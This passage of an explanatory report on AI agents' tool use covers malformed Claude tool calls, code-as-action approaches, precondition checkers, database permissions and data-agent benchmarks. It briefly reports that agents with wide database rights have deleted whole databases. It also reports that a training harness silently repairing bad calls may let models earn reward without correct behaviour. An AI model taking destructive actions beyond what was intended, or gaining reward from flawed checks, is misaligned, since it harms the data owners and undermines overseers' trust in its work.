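
One of Anthropic's examples is a flight search in which the number of passengers must be a whole number from 1 to 10. If a user asks for 12 seats, a model that reads the schema carefully may explain the problem without calling the tool. But if it starts writing 12, strict mode blocks the 2 after the 1, and the search may run for one passenger. Without strict mode, the tool could have rejected 12 and returned an error. Strict mode carried little risk of such a silent error in the Pi case, because the edit was already complete and the model only had to stop.

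### Training in a forgiving harness

Ronacher thinks the invented fields are a side effect of training. He suspects that reinforcement learning for recent Claude models used Claude Code or something close to it. Claude Code is closed source, but he read the compressed code that Anthropic ships to users and found that it repairs many malformed calls. It accepts `old_str` where its schema has `old_string`, and `path` where it has `file_path`. It converts values of the wrong type, fixes broken Unicode characters and drops fields it doesn't recognise, mostly without notifying the model. If a call leaks into the model's visible text, Claude Code prompts the model to try again.

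If a model trains in such a harness, a call with a stray field still makes the edit. The tests pass and the model gets its reward, so training does almost nothing to discourage the stray field. A harness that rejected the call would at least make the model use up a turn, and might make it fail the task.

This explains how the habit could survive, but not how it began. Ronacher guesses that it came from Claude Code's own edit tool, which takes an old text, a new text and an optional third setting, `replace_all`, for changing every match. Claude may have learned that a third setting sometimes follows the two texts. Pi has no such setting, so the model has no learned name for it and makes up a new one each time. This would explain both where the extra fields appear and why their names vary.

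Anthropic's documentation supports part of this account. The company trains Claude on the exact format of its own tools and warns that older versions of its text editor tool may not work with newer models. Skill with a tool evidently depends partly on its format. But according to Ronacher, Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, adapted very well to unfamiliar edit tools. If he is right about the cause, more training in one harness has made later models less flexible in others.

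The evidence for that cause is indirect. Ronacher observed the invalid calls and the repairs in Claude Code, but only Anthropic knows which harness it trained with and whether that harness made the same repairs. The success of strict mode isn't evidence either way, because strict mode would block an invented field whatever its cause. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why removing earlier reasoning would halve the error rate.

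A useful test would be to continue Baudis's session with the same model but give Pi a flat edit tool like Claude Code's. If the invented fields disappeared, that would support the idea that Claude is following a learned format. Testing the effect of the repairs would take more work. It would mean training two copies of an open model, one in a harness that repairs calls and one in a harness that rejects them, and then testing both with a new tool. Ronacher reports neither experiment.

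### Other possible causes

Pi itself may have contributed. Its release notes for version 1.6.0, from November 2026, list a fix for ordinary, non-strict Claude tools, whose schemas had left out the rule forbidding extra arguments. If this fault already existed in July and affected the objects inside the list of edits, Claude had not been shown the rule it was breaking. The notes don't establish either condition. Even if both were true, the fault alone wouldn't explain why older Claude models behaved differently with the same tool.

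Other fixes in Releasebot's reprint show that a harness fault can easily look like a model fault. Pi had omitted some shared definitions from the schemas it sent to Claude, which then wrote wrong arguments, such as a string where the tool needed an object. GPT, Grok and Microsoft's MAI-Code models, used through GitHub Copilot, had been filling in optional arguments with empty or invented values until Pi changed how it handled them. Although the fields themselves were real, a user watching the session might well have blamed the model.

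The session history may also have contributed to the errors. Models tend to continue patterns in their prompt, and Ronacher doesn't say whether Baudis's session already contained invalid calls before he continued it. If it did, the model may have been imitating them in some of the later errors, although copying alone would have repeated the same few field names.

Alternatively, the nested format may be hard to write. The older Claude models wrote it correctly, which counts against this explanation, and so did the OpenAI Codex models that Ronacher tried. The Codex evidence is weaker because Ronacher doesn't say whether Pi used strict mode for those models, which would have prevented them from adding a field.

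### Adapting the tool or repairing the call

In *Better Models*, a comment on Ronacher's post of the same title, Willison (2026) asked whether harnesses like Pi should carry several edit tools and pick the best one for the user's model. Each model could then use a familiar tool, which would help if models work best with the tools they practised on. Claude's edit tool uses search and replace, while OpenAI trains its models on `apply_patch`, which takes a patch. Carrying several tools would mean more code to maintain, and if a user switched models mid-session, the new model would have a history full of calls to a different tool.

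Harnesses can also repair calls, as Claude Code does. Dropping `requireUnique` from a correct edit saves a retry and probably does no harm. But suppose the model adds `replace_all: true` in a harness that has no such setting. If the harness drops the field, changes only the first match and reports success, the model will continue as if every match had changed. Repairs are safer when the harness reports them to the model, which could also help the model get the next call right.

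Pi has adopted some repairs of its own. Pi 0.84.2 began accepting a single edit that isn't wrapped in a list, and added an experimental strict mode for its read, shell, edit and write tools. According to Pi's *Changelog*, version 1.5.0 extended its automatic conversions, such as turning a numeric string into a number, to more kinds of tools.

In November, Pi also changed its default Claude model from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5. It is hard to tell from everyday use whether the newer model also invents fields, because a model in strict mode can't add a field even if it gives the comma a high probability. Testing this would require running Opus 5.5 through sessions like Baudis's with strict mode off.

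## Python code as the agent's action, and checks before it runs

Pi's edit tool lets a model make several changes in one call. A Python program that calls tools, like the suggested loop over twelve months of the shop's orders, can combine far more steps. But it also does more before the model sees any result, so a mistake can leave the job half done.

### One task, call by call and as a program

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, from November 2025, gives the example of a user asking which members of a 20-person team exceeded their travel budget in the third quarter. One tool lists the team, another returns a person's expenses, and a third returns the budget for a job level. The team has about 2,000 lines of expenses in total.

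With structured calls, the model has to fetch all of this and add up each person's expenses itself. With code, it could write:

```python
over = []
for person in get_team_members("engineering"):
    lines = get_expenses(person["id"], "Q3")
    spent = sum(line["amount"] for line in lines)
    limit = get_budget_by_level(person["level"])["travel_limit"]
    if spent > limit:
        over.append((person["name"], spent, limit))
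print(over)
```

The program runs in a sandbox and pauses at each tool call until the developer's software returns the result to it. Only the list that the program prints enters the model's prompt.

Suppose there are three job levels and each person's expenses take up 2,500 tokens, which roughly fits Anthropic's figure of 200 KB for the whole team. The costs would then be:

| Method | Passes through the model | Expense tokens in the final prompt | Expense tokens read over all passes |
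|---|---|---|---|
| One call per pass | 25 | 50,000 | 525,000 |
| Independent calls written together | 3 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| One program | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The total for one call per pass is high because the model rereads the earlier results each time, although caching makes this cheaper. Anthropic's count of more than 19 passes saved assumes one call per pass. A model that writes its independent calls together needs only one more pass than the program. The program's larger advantage is that the expense data stays out of the prompt and Python does the arithmetic.

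In Anthropic's own tests on complex research tasks, average token use fell 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy on an internal test of finding information rose from 25.6% to 28.5%.

A model can't detect anything odd in data it never reads. The program above, like Anthropic's version, adds up every expense line. If someone had charged a laptop to the same account, the total would be too high, and the model would receive only a name and two numbers. Anthropic advises against using programs when the model should reason about the intermediate results, and sees little benefit in them for a single quick lookup.

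### From CodeAct to tools as code libraries

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach as CodeAct. The researchers had 17 models act by writing Python, JSON (the structured format of most tool calls) or plain text. On 82 tasks that usually needed several tools, the best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% with Python, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. It took 5.5 turns on average with Python and more than 7.5 with the other formats.

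On a separate test of single calls, the same model scored 82.7% with JSON and 76.7% with Python. Its gain from Python on the harder tasks therefore probably came from combining calls rather than from Python being an easier format. No open model of the time solved more than 16% of the harder tasks in any format, so their results show little about which format works better.

By 2025, developers were connecting agents to so many tools that the definitions alone could fill much of a prompt. Anthropic describes a setup in which the definitions of 58 tools from five outside services took up about 55,000 tokens before the user had typed anything. *Code Mode*, by Varda and Pai, describes how the internet company Cloudflare instead turned the tools into a library in TypeScript, a typed form of JavaScript, and had the model write code that used it. Varda and Pai found that models could handle more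 tools, and more complex ones, this way. They suggest this is because models have learned from a lot of real TypeScript but only a few contrived examples of tool calls.

Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* proposed something similar that November. Each tool becomes a file in a folder tree, and the model lists the folders and reads only the files it needs. In Anthropic's example, this cuts token use from 150,000 to 2,000. The model's code can also copy customers' email addresses from a spreadsheet to a sales database without the model reading them. The drawback is that developers need a sandbox, resource limits and monitoring to run code written by a model.

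In February 2026 Cloudflare applied the method to its own services. Carey's *Code Mode* describes code written against a typed library as a compact plan. In a broadcast about the new version, also titled *Code Mode*, Tomé and Curry say the model can reach more than 2,500 operations through two tools whose descriptions take up about 1,000 tokens.

A shell already gives the model much of this, since the model can use it to run programs, filter their output and look up how they work. Willison (2025), commenting on Anthropic's post in *Code execution with MCP*, reported that he had stopped using MCP with coding agents because command-line programs and ordinary libraries worked better. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) supports this for office work. Agents that wrote programs to call a fixed set of tools used fewer tokens than agents that called the tools directly, with similar or slightly better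 results, but agents with only a shell did better still and cost less. The paper recommends the shell where developers can isolate it, and programs limited to approved tools where security rules require them.

### Gains and losses with newer models

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared JSON calls with Python programs on 309 tasks and 14 models. Eleven models did at least as well with Python, gaining 4.3 percentage points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra gained 10.6 points each.

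The other three, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, lost 20 to 27 points. They wrote the characters `\n` where Python needed a real line break, so any program longer than one line failed. The program was inside a shell command, which was itself a string in a tool call. JSON represents a line break as `\n`, so these models may have escaped it once too often. GPT-5.4-mini had this problem but the older GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano didn't, which counts against Patel and colleagues' view that success with code depends on a model's generation.

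Their experiment tested whether models wrote the right calls, but not how well they used the results, because the functions were stand-ins that returned only their own arguments. When one call depended on another's result, the model had to work out that result itself and write it into the program.

Programs had a clearer advantage when a task needed many calls at once. Claude Sonnet 5 could write 70 JSON calls in one response but never a complete set of 100, which it did manage with Python. GPT-5.6 Sol could write 100 calls in JSON, so the limit doesn't apply to every model. Python used fewer tokens once a task needed more than about 26 calls. Below that, the longer instructions for writing a program outweighed the saving.

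Patel and colleagues also had models look up tools in files, somewhat like Anthropic's folder tree. With this setup, accuracy fell by 32 points on average when they added unrelated functions to bring the total to 128. Average accuracy didn't fall when the prompt contained the whole library. Each condition had only 31 tasks, but every model's accuracy fell with file lookup, so saving tokens this way may make models less accurate.

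A coding agent's interface seems to affect its cost more than its success. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) replaced all the tools of Claude Code and Codex with a single tool that ran Python and shell code in a persistent session. They ran each task three times and compared the cost with that of the agent's usual tools or a shell without the editing tools, whichever was cheaper.

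| Tasks | Agent and model | Change in cost with the single code tool |
|---|---|---|
| 93 computing tasks | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | −24.6% |
| 93 computing tasks | Codex, GPT-5.5 | −6.7% (may be chance) |
| 100 SWE-bench tasks | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | +14.4% (may be chance) |
| 100 SWE-bench tasks | Codex, GPT-5.5 | −19.9% |

The share of tasks solved changed by less than three percentage points in every row. On SWE-bench, Claude wrote 40% more output with the code tool, partly because it had to write a script for every edit, and the difference grew the more it edited. But most of the extra cost came from failed runs. On tasks that Claude solved with every set of tools, the code tool cost only 4.1% more. Codex saved money on the same benchmark by combining several lookups in one script and printing less of what it found.

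These comparisons don't cover programs that stop halfway. Suppose a program refunds 20 orders and then tries to save a list of them in a folder that doesn't exist. The refunds have already gone through, so if the model corrects the path and runs the program again, customers may be refunded twice. Anthropic suggests programmatic calling for operations that are safe to repeat.

### How often calls have unmet preconditions

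The missing folder is an unmet precondition, something a call relies on that isn't there. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) looked for such calls in 4,398 SWE-agent trajectories. They searched the records for error messages, and annotators then checked each candidate against the state of the project just before the call. Of 120,801 calls, 9,595 (7.9%) had an unmet precondition. Shan and colleagues call these hallucinated tool calls, although the tool usually exists and only a file, package or name is missing.

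At least one such call occurred in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones. This doesn't mean that the calls caused the failures, because failed runs averaged 30 calls and successful runs 16, which gave failed runs more chances for an error. The rates per call were closer, at 8.2% and 6.2%.

| What was missing or wrong | Share of the 9,595 calls |
|---|---|
| File, folder or path | 43.3% |
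| Python package, module or name | 41.9% |
| Tool arguments or state of the editor | 14.7% |
| Software version | 0.04% |

Most of the file errors came from wrong paths in calls to SWE-agent's editor. Some of the Python errors came from packages that weren't installed and functions that a module didn't contain.

Shan and colleagues tracked 1,606 failed commands to see whether the agent later ran what it had intended. In 69.7% of cases it did, after a median of 3 steps and 22,400 tokens. That is about 7,500 tokens per step, most of which was probably the earlier conversation. In the other 30.3%, the agent never returned to the command, continued for a median of 18 more steps and failed the task.

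The trajectories came from a public collection of 80,036 runs by the cloud company Nebius. Nebius' *Scaling data collection for training software engineering agents* says that various open-weight models produced the runs. In later rounds, most were versions of Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B that Nebius had trained on earlier runs. These models were weak by current standards. The Qwen model that Nebius trained on the data solved 19.2% of a 50-task sample from SWE-bench Verified.

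Newer models probably make fewer of these errors. Shan and colleagues later ran SWE-agent on 385 SWE-bench Verified tasks, using Qwen3.8-27B in their live tests. Their checker flagged 50 of the 3,829 calls it examined, or 1.3%. The tasks differed and the checker misses some errors, so the true drop from 7.9% is uncertain.

### Testing preconditions before a call runs

StateMirror is the checker that Shan and colleagues built. It sits in the harness and examines each call before it runs, without using a language model. Suppose the model in the shop example writes a script, `check.py`, containing the line `from report import load_order`. The function's real name is `load_orders`. When the model proposes the command `python check.py`, StateMirror reads both the command and the script and makes a list of what must be true:

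```
file_exists(/shop/check.py)           true
importable(report)                    true
symbol_defined(report, load_order)    false
```

The harness checks each item without running the script or changing anything. For the first, it looks for the file on disk. For the others, it searches the project and the installed packages for a module called `report`, then searches that module for the name `load_order`. Because the name isn't there, the harness returns a warning instead of running the command, and the model can then correct the spelling.

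The tests depend on what the call does. A call that reads a file requires the file to exist, but one that creates a file requires only the folder. If StateMirror can't work out a path from the text, or a test is inconclusive, it lets the call through. It also allows some calls that an agent may use to diagnose a problem, such as running an existing test file to see which package is missing.

Shan and colleagues evaluated StateMirror on 2,508 calls from failed runs of four coding agents, of which 1,401 had an unmet precondition. StateMirror flagged 1,075 calls, 1,011 of them correctly, for a precision of 0.940. It missed 390 bad calls, so its recall, the share of bad calls it caught, was 0.722. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.817. Three language models had lower F1 scores, from 0.565 to 0.604, and typically took 15 to 18 seconds per call, compared with 1.5 milliseconds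 for StateMirror. But the models had only a summary of the project and couldn't look for files themselves.

More than half of the calls in this test were bad, which makes a high F1 score easier to get. Flagging every call for which StateMirror could list a precondition, without checking whether the precondition held, would have scored 0.728. Most calls in normal use are fine, so even a low rate of false alarms could produce more wrong warnings than right ones. This didn't happen in the run of 385 tasks, where 46 of the 50 warnings were correct.

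Shan and colleagues measured the savings on 79 Qwen3.8-27B runs in which StateMirror had flagged a call. They replayed each run up to that call, then let the model continue with StateMirror blocking bad calls. Average token use was 11.8% lower than in the original runs, and time was 15.8% lower. The number of tasks solved stayed at 48 of 79. The 79 runs came from a set of 475, so if the others used similar numbers of tokens, the token saving across the whole set would be about 2%.

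StateMirror may have left the success rate unchanged because most of these errors are clean failures, and models often recover from those without help. Strong models, for example, recovered on their own from the kind of failed edits that CODESTRUCT prevents.

Checking a program before it runs is more useful when the program would change something before reaching the error. In the refund example, StateMirror could find the missing folder before any money went out, provided the path appeared in the code. If the program built the path while running, the check might not catch the missing folder. Nearly three quarters of StateMirror's misses occurred because it failed to extract the precondition or to reconstruct a file it needed to inspect.

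### Checking shell commands

Althoubi also built a checker for shell commands. It finds syntax errors with `bash -n`, which parses a command without running it, and uses `which` to check whether the program exists. It then compares the command's options with those in the program's help text.

The test set had 9,930 commands for 482 programs. A fifth were valid examples from a public collection. Althoubi made the rest by introducing one of four errors: bad syntax, a program that doesn't exist, an invalid long option such as `--colur`, or an invalid short one such as `-z`. Each error accounted for a quarter of the invalid commands.

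| Checks used | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax and program exists | 50.0% | 0% |
| The same, plus all options | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| The same, but skipping ambiguous options | 95.8% | 7.0% |

The syntax and program checks caught all the syntax and program errors, which made up half of the invalid commands. All the false alarms came from the option check, which rejected real options that it didn't find in the help text. Skipping options with one dash and several letters, such as `-rn`, reduced the false alarms without reducing the number of errors caught. But none of Althoubi's invented errors had this form, so the test couldn't show which errors skipping these options might miss.

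A 10% false-alarm rate is high when most commands are valid. If 20 of an agent's 1,000 commands were invalid, the full checker would flag about 19 of them, along with 98 valid commands. Althoubi therefore recommends blocking a command only for bad syntax or a missing program, and giving a warning for a doubtful option. Even the check for a missing program can be wrong in a live session, because `which` doesn't find aliases and functions defined in the shell.

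The mix of errors was also artificial. In the trajectories that Shan and colleagues studied, the category for commands, tests and software versions contained only 4 of the 9,595 calls. Wrong paths were far more common, and Althoubi's checker doesn't test paths. Althoubi also tried the checker on 42 commands written by a Claude model, but all were valid, so this test couldn't measure how many real errors the checker would catch.

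Neither checker can detect a valid but wrong command, or a mistaken belief about the task that causes trouble only many steps later. Both would have missed the original bug in the shop example, because the faulty query used a real table and real columns and ran without an error.

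## SQL: queries that run but answer the wrong question

A query can run without an error and still answer a different question from the one the user asked, as the shop's original sales query did. An agent usually has to run more queries to find this kind of failure.

### How an agent gets access to a database

A program needs a database's address, and usually an account name and password, to connect to it. The harness can hide these from the model and offer it a tool that accepts only a query. Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) describe such a harness in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* They used it in their Data Agent Benchmark (DAB), which tests agents that answer questions from company data. Its four tools list the tables in a database, run a query, run Python on the results, and submit the answer, which ends the run. The harness gives the model only a short name for each database.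 Claude Code and Codex instead reached the same databases through the shell, with command-line programs such as `sqlite3`. An agent with a shell may also be able to read a password stored on the machine.

The account determines what the agent can do. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, an administrator could set up two roles for the shop:

```sql
CREATE ROLE shop_reader LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON orders TO shop_reader;

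CREATE ROLE shop_clerk LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT, UPDATE ON orders TO shop_clerk;
```

If an agent connected as `shop_reader` tries to change an order, the database returns an error. An agent connected as `shop_clerk` can change orders but can't delete them, though an `UPDATE` without a `WHERE` condition would still change every order in the table. Agents with wider rights have deleted whole databases. A read-only role like `shop_reader` is safer than a harness that only checks whether a query starts with `SELECT`, because a `SELECT` in PostgreSQL can call a function that changes data. SQLite, the system behind `shop.db`, has no user accounts, so the harness would open the file in read-only mode instead.

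A read-only agent can still read private data in any table it can access, or slow the server with a huge query. DAB's harness stops any call after 600 seconds.

Once connected, an agent typically lists the tables and columns, looks at a few rows with a query such as `SELECT * FROM orders LIMIT 5`, and then tests parts of the final query. Sample rows show things that column names may not, such as whether a date is stored as text. In DAB, this kind of exploration made up 51% of GPT-5.5's tool calls, 39% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 22% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

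DAB's harness saves any result longer than 10,000 characters to a file, which the model can open later, so that long results don't fill the prompt. A `LIMIT` clause in the query is riskier because the database returns only some of the rows, and the model may treat them as the full result. In one failed run, the model fetched 200 reviews and 500 books with `LIMIT` and calculated average ratings from only those rows.

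### A total that counts one order twice

Suppose the shop also has a table of parcels, and that it sent order 1 in two parcels:

```
orders                             parcels
id  month    amount  status        id  order_id
1   2026-03  120     paid          71  1
2   2026-03  130     paid          72  1
3   2026-03  50      cancelled     73  2
```

The user asks for the total value of the March orders that have shipped. The model writes:

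```sql
SELECT SUM(o.amount)
FROM orders o JOIN parcels p ON p.order_id = o.id
WHERE o.month = '2026-03';
```

The database returns 370, but the right answer is 250. A join pairs each order with every parcel that matches it, so order 1 appears twice and the sum is 120 + 120 + 130. A follow-up query exposes the mistake by counting the rows and the orders separately:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*), COUNT(DISTINCT o.id)
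FROM orders o JOIN parcels p ON p.order_id = o.id
WHERE o.month = '2026-03';
```

The result is `3|2`, three rows for two orders. A rougher check would also have worked here: all the March orders together come to 300, so the shipped ones can't come to 370. To correct the query, the model can use the parcels only as a filter:

```sql
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders
WHERE month = '2026-03'
  AND id IN (SELECT order_id FROM parcels);
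```

Changing the first query to `SUM(DISTINCT o.amount)` would also give 250, but only by luck. If two different orders cost the same, the query would count only one of them.

*Analytics Agent Bench* (Sikaria, 2026) reports a real case in which an agent at Sikaria's company calculated how much potential business a conference had influenced and got 4.4 times the correct figure. The agent double-counted deals by counting each customer's deals once for every person from that customer. It also included deals that began before the conference and people who registered but never came. Counting rows would have exposed the repeated deals, but the agent could not have learned from the tables it was given that it should exclude the earlier deals and the people who didn't attend.

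Misreading a column can also produce a wrong answer, even without a join. *Arming Data Agents with Tribal Knowledge* (Agarwal, Biswal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sales table with a `brand` column filled in for only some products. The `name` column reliably starts with the brand, as in "Nike Air Max". A query for average sales by `brand` runs without error but leaves many products out of their brand's average. Comparing `COUNT(*)` with `COUNT(brand)`, which skips empty values, would show that brands are missing.

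### The Data Agent Benchmark

Older tests of SQL writing mostly give a model one clean database and ask for one query. Before building DAB, Ma and colleagues spent about two months studying six companies that were developing data agents, and found that the companies' data was rarely that clean. One question might need several databases with different query languages. The same customer might have a different identifier in each one, and some facts might exist only in free text or depend on knowledge that wasn't in the data.

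According to EPIC Data Lab's *Data Agent Benchmark* page, the March 2026 version of the benchmark had 54 questions on 12 datasets. Ma and colleagues have since expanded it to 104 questions on 17 datasets. Every question needs at least two databases, and the datasets have up to 2,754 tables each.

Company data is private, so the researchers deliberately damaged public data instead. In one dataset, they put a table of books in PostgreSQL and a table of reviews in SQLite. A book that is `bid_123` in one table may be `bref_123` in the other. They also removed the publication date and had GPT-4o work it into a prose description. To find the decade with the best-rated books, an agent has to extract the year from the text, match the identifiers and combine the two tables, usually in Python.

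A script written for each question checks whether the right answer appears in the agent's response. It allows small differences in numbers and spelling. If the answer is a list, the response must contain every correct item, but the script doesn't penalise wrong ones, so an agent that lists far too many items can still pass. Each agent tries every question five times, and the final score gives each dataset equal weight.

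| Model and harness | Correct on a single attempt | Tool calls per run | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 57% | 12.7 | $484 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, four-tool harness | 52% | 24.9 | $294 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 48% | 30.3 | $705 |

The models ran in different harnesses, so the table doesn't rank the models themselves. GPT-5.5 tended to write one large program while Claude ran many small commands, which probably explains much of the difference in cost.

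The best agent's score rose to 70% when it had to answer each question correctly only once in five attempts. It therefore sometimes failed questions it could solve, but a user who got five different answers wouldn't know which was right.

All three agents had a description of the databases and hints about the damage. Removing the hints changed their scores by at most four percentage points, and two of the three did slightly better without them. In one case, a hint about damaged identifiers made an agent abandon a correct answer to a question that the damage didn't affect.

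### Why the agents failed

Two of the researchers read 30 failed runs and defined categories of failure. GPT-5 then sorted 196 failed runs into these categories, and GPT-5.4 repeated the sorting as a check.

| Cause of the wrong answer | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Right plan and data, faulty implementation | 57% | 44% |
| Wrong plan | 31% | 42% |
| Wrong table or column | 11% | 13% |
| No real attempt | 1% | 1% |

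The two models' labels differ on how many plans were wrong, and a researcher who reviewed 30 of GPT-5's labels fully agreed with only 20. But in both models' labels and in the researcher's review, choosing the wrong data caused errors much less often than a bad plan or a faulty implementation did.

Many of the implementation errors occurred when agents extracted facts from text. To find a book's publication year, one agent searched for four-digit numbers starting with 19 or 20 and took the smallest. For a book from 2004, it found 1932, which was part of the ISBN. In a set of cancer records, a search for `MALE` also matched `FEMALE`. No agent solved any of the three questions about patents, where the dates took so many forms that the agents' search patterns missed some. Printing a few extracted values next to the original text would expose errors like these.

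The wrong plans included an average of averages. Suppose a decade has two books, one with a single five-star review and one with nine three-star reviews. The average of the two books' ratings is 4.0, but the average of all ten reviews is 3.2. DAB's answer averages all the reviews directly, so an agent that averaged each book's ratings first was marked wrong. But the user had asked for the decade with the highest average rating, which a careful analyst might have calculated either way.

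*Evals for Data Agents*, a set of notes on a talk by Shankar, reports that agents often stuck to their first plan even after the data contradicted it.

### The best scores so far

*Learned Enterprise Data Comprehension* (Torres and Mills, 2026) reported the highest DAB score found, 94.67%, in September. That ranked first among 40 leaderboard entries at the time, but it is for the 54-question version, so it isn't comparable with GPT-5.5's 57% on the full set. The benchmark's reference agent, with Claude Opus 4.6, scored 55.51% on the same 54 questions. Torres and Mills reached 84.13% with Claude Opus 5 in their own harness, and gained the last 10.5 points by training a separate system to recognise columns with the same role, such as `buyer_id` and `customer_id`, and select the relevant ones for the model.

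The 12 datasets count equally, so a system that failed every patents question could score at most 91.7%. Torres and Mills must therefore have solved some of the questions that all three of Ma and colleagues' agents failed. Torres and Mills's code is proprietary, which makes it hard for others to build on the result.

Models have improved on easier data analysis too. *Two Years of LLM Progress on Data Analysis*, from the charting company Plotly, reports that no model earned an A on the company's 43-item exam until July 2026. By November, four had passed every item.

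Newer tests add difficulties that DAB leaves out. In *DSABench* (2026), the agent has to work out which databases it needs, and 618 of the 815 tasks require several together.

### Wrong answers in BIRD and Spider 2.0

BIRD and Spider 2.0 are two of the most widely used tests of SQL writing. Each example has a question, a database and a reference query written by a person. A model's query counts as correct if it returns the same result as the reference query, so a mistake in the reference can cause a correct query to be marked wrong.

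*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) found problems in 263 (52.8%) of 498 examples in BIRD Mini-Dev, a selection from BIRD's development set. In Spider 2.0-Snow, which uses the cloud database Snowflake, it found problems in 76 (62.8%) of the 121 examples with public reference queries.

An agent running OpenAI's o3 tested each reference query with a series of smaller queries and wrote a report. Two of the four researchers then independently checked every flagged example, and all four discussed any disagreements. They confirmed 228 of 274 flags in BIRD and 70 of 79 in Spider. They found the other errors by looking for similar mistakes elsewhere in the same databases and, for BIRD, by drawing on an earlier audit by the company Arcwise.

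| Problem (an example can have several) | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Query doesn't fit the wording of the question | 77 | 37 |
| Query misuses the data or the schema | 152 | 44 |
| Mistaken knowledge of the subject | 28 | 9 |
| Ambiguous question or output format | 78 | 18 |

Some annotators made the same mistake as the model in the parcel example. In four Spider examples, a join or a similar operation repeated rows and the query didn't remove the duplicates. In BIRD, one annotator took "K-12", which includes kindergarten, to mean grades 1 to 12.

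These rates could be too low, because people didn't fully check every example that the agent passed. They could also be too high, because they include ambiguous questions for which the reference query may be one reasonable reading. The Spider figure applies to the reference queries as of August 2025, and Spider's developers updated them that October.

To measure the effect on scores, Jin and Zhu drew 100 random examples from BIRD's full development set and found that 48 needed correcting. They ran 16 open-source agents on the original and corrected versions. Twelve scored higher on the corrected version and four scored lower. CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, and from seventh place to a tie for first, while the former leader, Contextual-SQL, fell to seventh. Two other agents fell nine places and one rose nine.

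CHESS was often marked wrong for correct queries. In 12 examples it gained credit when only the reference query was corrected, and in 11 of these its original query already matched the new reference. In five of the 12, the annotator had left out `DISTINCT` when counting. In two examples, SFT CodeS-15B, a model fine-tuned for SQL, had also left out `DISTINCT`, and it lost credit when the references were corrected.

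Jin and Zhu compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The agents' ranking on the uncorrected sample was close to their ranking on the full development set (0.85), so the sample was fairly representative. The correlation between the sample rankings before and after correction was only 0.32. With 16 agents, two unrelated rankings could easily have a correlation of this size by chance.

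A agent's rank on the BIRD leaderboard is therefore weak evidence for choosing it over another, especially when their scores are only a few points apart. With 100 questions, a score of 81% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, even if every reference answer is right. Still, most of the agents scored higher once the answers were corrected, so the audit doesn't show that progress on these tests isn't real. A company choosing an agent will probably learn more from testing it on the company's own questions, with carefully checked answers.

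### When to look something up, ask or state an assumption

Some questions can't be answered correctly from the database alone. *BenchPress* (Wenz, Bouattour and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of MIT's data warehouse ask about the "J-term", a one-month term in January. It also warns that columns called `user_id` in different tables of a company's warehouse may refer to different things. An agent couldn't work out from the tables that one company in Ma and colleagues' study called a deal "at risk" if it was due to close within 30 days with a probability below 50%, or if the customer had billing problems or was using the product less.

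Such definitions often exist, and the most useful place to look for them may be the queries analysts have already written. Sikaria's team gave an agent with read-only access 107 real business questions. Given only the table definitions, it answered 32% correctly. Adding documentation and other descriptions of the data raised accuracy to at most 44%. With definitions of business measures extracted from past queries, accuracy reached 83%. On the 61 questions that needed a join, it rose from 11% to 82%.

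In this test, a company evaluated its own methods on its own data. The questions included figures from existing dashboards, so the past queries may have contained nearly the right answer. The gain would then be smaller for new kinds of question, though people in a company tend to ask for the same figures repeatedly.

Agarwal and colleagues had an agent learn from its mistakes instead. Their system, TK-Boost, gives the agent practice questions with known answers, then changes a wrong query one clause at a time until it returns the right result. It then writes a short note based on the correction, such as an instruction to look for brands in the `name` column instead of `brand`. The system shows the agent this note when it later drafts a query that uses those columns. Accuracy rose by up to 16.9% on Spider 2.0 and 13.7% on BIRD, compared with less than 5% for methods that only stored past examples.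 Both benchmarks contain errors, so some notes may have led the agent to repeat an annotator's mistake.

Commercial products also look for context outside the database. OpenAI's Data agent, launched in September 2026, searches Slack messages, dashboards and files as well as data warehouses. OpenAI published no benchmark results for it (Kerner, 2026, *OpenAI's new data agent skips a benchmark*).

If the agent can't find a definition, it can ask the user, but these tests give it little reason to. Ma and colleagues reworded ambiguous questions until only one answer was possible. Their four-tool harness also forbids plain text, so the model can address the user only by submitting a final answer. Sikaria's team counted a refusal as a wrong answer. A high score on either test is therefore weak evidence that an agent knows when to ask.

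In the shop, a request for "March sales" could mean 300 with the cancelled order or 250 without it. The agent can run both queries before deciding whether to ask the user. If the totals were the same, it wouldn't matter which one the user meant. Since they differ, the agent could look for an existing rule, such as the test in the first example that expected 250. If there is no rule and the user is available, a short question takes little of their time. If the user is unavailable, the agent can report that March sales were 250, leaving out one cancelled order worth 50, which the user can easily correct. Stating an assumption is not enough if the agent is about to act on it, for example by paying sales commissions, because the money may have gone out before the user reads it.

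## The shell: how 1,794 terminal runs succeeded or failed

A shell lets an agent run any program on the machine, including programs that query databases, edit files and send requests over the internet. Some developers argue that an agent with a shell needs few other tools, because nobody has to write a separate one for every operation.

### A shell, a browser or ready-made tools

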